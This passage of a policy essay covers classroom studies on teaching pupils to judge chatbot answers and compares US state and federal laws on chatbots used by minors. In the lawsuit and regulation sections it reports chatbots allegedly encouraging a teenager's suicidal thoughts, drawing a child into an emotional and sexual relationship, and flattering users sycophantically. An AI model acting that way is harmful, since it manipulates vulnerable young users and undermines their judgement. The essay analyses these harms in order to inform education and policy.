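Before giving Estonian students maths puzzles, Puppart and Aru randomly assigned some of them to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it properly. The text didn't significantly reduce their acceptance of wrong recommendations, but it made them ignore more of the right ones. Students who learn that a chatbot makes mistakes, but not how to recognise them, can do little more than doubt its answers in general.

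A more practical lesson had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. Those 76 learned why a language model can write fluently and still be wrong, and discussed common faults in its answers. In small groups, they then predicted whether the model would answer a question well, put the question to it, judged the reply and tried to improve on it. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot.

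For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, which made a poor answer likely.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a well-specified question | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used an underspecified question | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an underspecified question | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Pupils used good questions more often than poor ones, by about 13 percentage points without the workshop and 23 points with it. A wider gap is the hoped-for result, but the difference between the gaps wasn't statistically significant (p = .228). The increase in follow-up questions is more convincing. Pupils who attended the workshop also did modestly better on the problems.

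The workshop pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's reply was correct depended more on whether the question had been a good one. Clerc and colleagues take this as a sign of greater accuracy. It is encouraging, but these results don't show how many wrong answers each group accepted.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 more who didn't finish. Most pupils used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

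These two studies differ in many ways, so we can't be sure why one lesson seemed to help and the other didn't. The French pupils were younger, and their task was to manage a conversation rather than accept or reject a recommendation. But they also saw the system fail, and reading about its failures can't quite replace that. Lee and See would call what they saw information about performance. Practice with feedback also helped the middle-school pupils in *Detecting AI Impostors*.

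Seeing errors could also make trust more specific. Pupils could write down how sure they are of each chatbot answer, check it, and keep a tally for each subject. After a month, they might know that the chatbot is excellent at algebra and poor at local history. As models improve, though, a class might see few mistakes in a month. The teacher would then need to show pupils past errors, and say how rare they are so that pupils don't become too suspicious.

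More knowledge about AI doesn't always mean better judgement. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, reports that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge have the best calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. It also cites a study in which people with stronger general digital skills trusted medical AI more, while those who knew more about AI itself trusted it less. How closely pupils' trust matches an AI's reliability is therefore a better measure of a school's AI teaching than whether they trust AI more or less.

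The French workshop didn't teach pupils to notice when a chatbot is flattering them or to check its facts elsewhere, two skills that matter most with warm chatbots. A lesson could cover both by giving pupils the same wrong answer in a plain tone and an affectionate one, with a reliable source to check it against. Half the class would see the plain version first and half the affectionate one, and they would decide whether to believe it. The pupils would then learn the right answer and could count how many of them had believed the affectionate version.

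## What laws and companies require for users under 18

Lawmakers wrote many of the current rules after parents sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn her 14-year-old son into an emotional and sexual relationship that contributed to his suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. When New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill in 2026, Assembly sponsor Alex Bores cited Raine's death as a reason for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe'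 chatbot behavior with kids*).

The parents' lawsuits are about suicide and emotional dependence, and the laws that followed mostly address the same problems, with much less on ordinary wrong answers. They regulate what a chatbot discloses about itself, its emotional manner, who may use it and for how long, and occasionally how reliable it is.

### Disclosure

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is talking to AI. If the conversation continues, the company must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

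The girl with the headache would probably never see the three-hour reminder, because her conversation takes five minutes. If she had given a false age when she signed up, the company also might not know that it should show her one.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companies must instead repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child. The law sets no interval, so a company could time the reminder based on what the child is asking rather than on elapsed time.

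The deletion has no specified start date, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. The state may therefore not require timed reminders for minors during the first half of 2027. It would still require a notice to anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human.

Other states have made similar rules. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to AI, some only at the start of a conversation and others throughout a long one. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

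China's internet regulator included a reminder after two hours of continuous use in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like interactive services. In the United States, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require a reminder every 30 minutes. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google says it wants Congress to require a disclaimer that chatbots are not sentient.

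There is little experimental evidence that these disclosure rules reduce overreliance. Explaining what a robot lacked made young children trust its good intentions less, but nobody has shown that reminders help teenagers reject a chatbot's wrong answers. A disclosure also doesn't help users work out which answers to doubt. It still seems right to require one at the start of a conversation, because people are entitled to know what they are talking to, but the case for repeating it every few hours is much weaker.

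### Emotional manner

Ten of the 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared add protections for minors. These laws generally require "reasonable measures" against sexual content, features such as points and rewards that keep children using the product, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. The two exceptions were the laws in Rhode Island and New York, but New York has since passed the most detailed law.

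Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that a company may not provide to anyone under 18. It doesn't ban companion chatbots for minors, although some descriptions suggest it does. Several of the prohibited features involve affection. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or that it has a personal relationship with the user. It may not present anything as its personal opinion, make emotional appeals, flatter the user, or heighten the user's feelings beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. Other prohibited features involve sexual content, self-harm and encouragement to keep secrets.

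The law applies to companion apps and to any other generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots. A homework assistant like ChatGPT therefore has to comply.

California's SB 1119 regulates many of the same behaviors, with more qualifications. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

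The table below applies a plain reading of both laws to some things a chatbot might tell the girl. Neither set of rules is in force yet, so no court has tested these readings.

| Reply to a 13-year-old | Does California forbid it? | Does New York forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I care about you so much." | Yes, as a claim of emotion | Yes, as a claim of emotion |
| "I'll always be here for you." | Perhaps, if it encourages reliance for emotional support | Probably, as a claim to a personal relationship |
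| "It must be a relief that the headache has gone." | No | Perhaps, as unsolicited comment on her feelings |
| "I think you should rest." | No | Perhaps, as a personal opinion |
| "You don't have a concussion, so you can play." | Yes, as an attempt at diagnosis | No, unless it counts as sycophancy |
| A wrong answer about algebra | No | No |

California's list comes close to the honest warmth that some researchers and companies favour, since it lets chatbots express sympathy but not claim to have feelings. New York's could restrict some expressions of sympathy as well. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, told Levy it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A cautious company might make its chatbot curt with everyone under 18. The rule on opinions could even discourage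 the phrase "I'm not sure, but...", which a cautious lawyer might read as an opinion. In one experiment, that phrase helped adults reject wrong medical answers.

New York also bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or other personal matters if it comes from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier. Legislators presumably wanted to stop companies from using a child's confidences to build intimacy, which is a reasonable aim. But if the girl describes her injury on Friday night and opens a new conversation on Saturday to ask whether she can play, the chatbot would have to ignore the injury unless she mentions it again. California avoids this problem by requiring memory between conversations to be off by default, with an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

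California and New York also treat sycophancy differently. The June 2026 version of California's SB 1119 defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement, and required companies to prevent excessive cases, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law mentions only excessive praise and flattery. A chatbot can tell a boy he is right about something false without praising him, so the law may not cover the most harmful behaviour. New York bans sycophancy by name but doesn't define it.

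Experiments support rules against flattery better than rules against chatbots claiming to have feelings. Adults became more certain that they were right in a quarrel after a chatbot flattered them. Adolescents feel closer to a chatbot that claims to have feelings, but there is little evidence that such claims lead anyone to accept wrong answers. Legislators could still ban these claims because they are false or because they encourage dependence. Neither kind of rule addresses wrong answers given in a neutral tone.

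The companies' own rules resemble California's more than New York's. Under the principles OpenAI published in December 2025 for users under 18, its models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat "teens like teens" and set clear expectations. These principles are sensible, but Common Sense Media still found phrases implying that the chatbot had feelings when it tested the teen version of ChatGPT.

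Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the tension between warmth and accuracy more directly. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and rules out even white lies. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also show that it cares about the person having other support. The company wrote this guidance for adults, since it doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its Claude app, but the part about honesty would suit a 13-year-old at least as well. Like OpenAI's principles, the constitution describes how the company wants its model to behave, and only tests can show whether the model does so.

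### Access

Connecticut's law forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that the law's list of harmful interactions is broader than other states'. The list includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. This standard is demanding because almost any general chatbot can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough. A company that takes the standard literally might exclude minors altogether.

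California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message (California Legislature, *AB 1064*), he called the interactions it aimed to stop "abhorrent" but said he didn't want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He also argued that young people can't prepare for a future with widespread AI if the state prevents them from using it. Connecticut's legislators evidently weighed the same risk differently.

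From July 2027, SB 1119 will require default settings that limit children's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and companies must let parents shut off access completely for children under 16. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools."

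Sycophancy tends to grow as people keep talking to a model, which is some reason to want shorter conversations. But in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, models gave in within five messages, which a teenager can send in a few minutes. A one-hour limit may help a child who would otherwise talk to a character until 2 a.m., but it will rarely prevent the kind of failure those tests measured.

All these rules depend on knowing who is a child. California lets companies either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections designed for children. New York allows the 12 features only for users whom the company has found to be adults by an approved method, so an adult who refuses to prove her age must use the children's version. The company can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification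 or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information afterwards. This will reassure some people who share Ambrose's objections to age checks, but far from all of them.

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signs such as the account's age, the times of day its owner is active and the age the owner gave. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age. The system can identify a 13-year-old who lied about her age when she signed up, but it will also make mistakes. For example, a 16-year-old who is active at the same hours as an adult may get the adult version.

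Two companies have withdrawn products from minors. Character.AI limited minors' open-ended chat to two hours a day, then ended it in November 2025 and offered them interactive stories instead. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta said the passages were mistakes and removed them. It announced parental controls that October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Its general assistant stayed available to teenagers.

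Removing a product prevents teenagers from trusting it too much, but whether this helps them depends on what they use instead, which nobody has shown. Brewster and colleagues found that general assistants handled simulated crises far better than companion chatbots, so a teenager who switches from a companion to an assistant is probably safer, while one who switches to an obscure companion app that never asks for his age probably isn't. Access rules also don't make the chatbots teenagers still use more reliable.

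### Reliability

A few provisions address whether a chatbot responds correctly, most commonly in a crisis. All 12 of the laws that Tobey and colleagues describe require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Oregon's law also requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. For credible and imminent threats, SB 1119 also requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would endanger the child, or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

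These rules make sense because users can't tell from ordinary use how a chatbot will handle an emergency. But a company can comply with a law that requires a protocol even if its protocol works badly. Chatbots have missed indirect signs of self-harm and given crisis resources to teenagers who asked about ADHD, and unless somebody measured these errors, a company could consider its protocol to be working in both cases.

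Several states also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, including dietitians and lawyers. Tobey and colleagues link these provisions to a worry that people place "undue trust" in systems that seem to give professional advice. Of the common provisions, these come closest to the idea of calibration. Their aim fits the evidence fairly well, because adults' stated trust depends much more on how competent a chatbot seems than on how warm it is. But the provisions only remove false credentials, so a chatbot can still sound like an expert if it never mentions a qualification.

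SB 1119 bans a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child unless it is a regulated medical device, even if its diagnosis would be correct. That may be wise for concussion, because a chatbot can't examine the child. But a company that applied the ban too broadly might also stop its chatbot from explaining that a headache the day after a knock to the head can be a sign of concussion, which a child with that headache needs to know.

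California's required risk assessments could improve chatbots' reliability more than any list of banned phrases. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, a company must evaluate the risks of foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. Dangerous advice about a head injury belongs in such an assessment. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is useful because models that warmth training had made less accurate still did well on standard tests of general ability.

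The final law left out some of the bill's stronger provisions. The June 2026 version would have made companies assess how risks differ "across age groups and developmental stages", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have required annual audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law requires the first audit by 2029 and another every two years after that, but the full reports stay confidential and only summaries must be made public. It also drops the comparison between age groups, which is unfortunate because an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old may need quite different protection.

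Companies with annual revenue under $500 million don't need an audit until 2032, which spares start-ups a large expense. But many of the companion services that did worst in Brewster and colleagues' test probably fall below that revenue threshold, so auditors may reach the riskiest products last.

None of these laws requires a company to measure calibration, and New York's doesn't mention accuracy. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The tracker covers only the bills that are advancing through state legislatures and Congress, and sorts their provisions into 19 categories, from advertising limits to family accounts. There are categories for testing and for human-like or emotional systems, but none for whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones.

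California does require one test that could include such a measure. By 2028, and every two years afterwards, companies must test their interface with representative samples of children and parents to check that they can find and use the safety features. In the same session, a company could show each child ten right and ten wrong answers on harmless subjects, in the chatbot's usual tone, and ask which ones the child would accept. With 200 children, and assuming the same variation between people as in the earlier calculations, this would estimate their discrimination between right and wrong answers to within about 0.04. The company could correct the wrong answers before the children went home, then report whether the figure had risen or fallen since the last version. Regulators would learn more about misplaced trust from an inexpensive test like this than from a count of forbidden phrases.

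### Who shaped the state bills

Technology companies helped shape several of these laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills introduced in early 2026 in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with similar changes that favoured companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused Meta and Google. The bills also limited who could sue, in some cases to the state attorney general alone, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

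Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its part in the drafting. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called this a familiar method in which lobbyists supply whole bills and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The group itself objected to the provisions on minors, arguing that Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behaviour.

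The similar wording suggests coordination, but doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills. Companies also didn't get everything they might have wanted. Arizona isn't among the 12 states with a law, and Nebraska's law came through a different bill. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* calls Colorado's law "industry-backed", but the final version requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages rather than wait for children to disclose them.

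Advocates for children also write bills. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, and it passed despite opposition from technology and business groups. In California, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a joint ballot measure in early 2026, then dropped it after other child safety groups objected to its content and the process. SB 1119 grew out of that measure's framework.

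Companies have an obvious reason to prefer rules that cost little to follow and make compliance easy to prove, such as a requirement to show a disclaimer. Publishing how often a chatbot makes errors with sad teenagers who believe something false would be expensive and harder to prove. Still, a company's involvement doesn't make a rule bad, and engineers often know best what a model can do.

### Bills in Congress

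Congress has not yet agreed on a national rule. The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety measures at the end of June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later approved four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. These conflict with the House package, which several senators have called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

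Senators have also introduced bills on chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, responds to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or behaving romantically with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The GUARD Act goes furthest and would ban AI companions for minors. In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence policy bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

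*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another proposal, a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws. If Congress passed it without an exception for child safety, companies might never have to follow the new rules in New York and California, which don't take effect until 2027.
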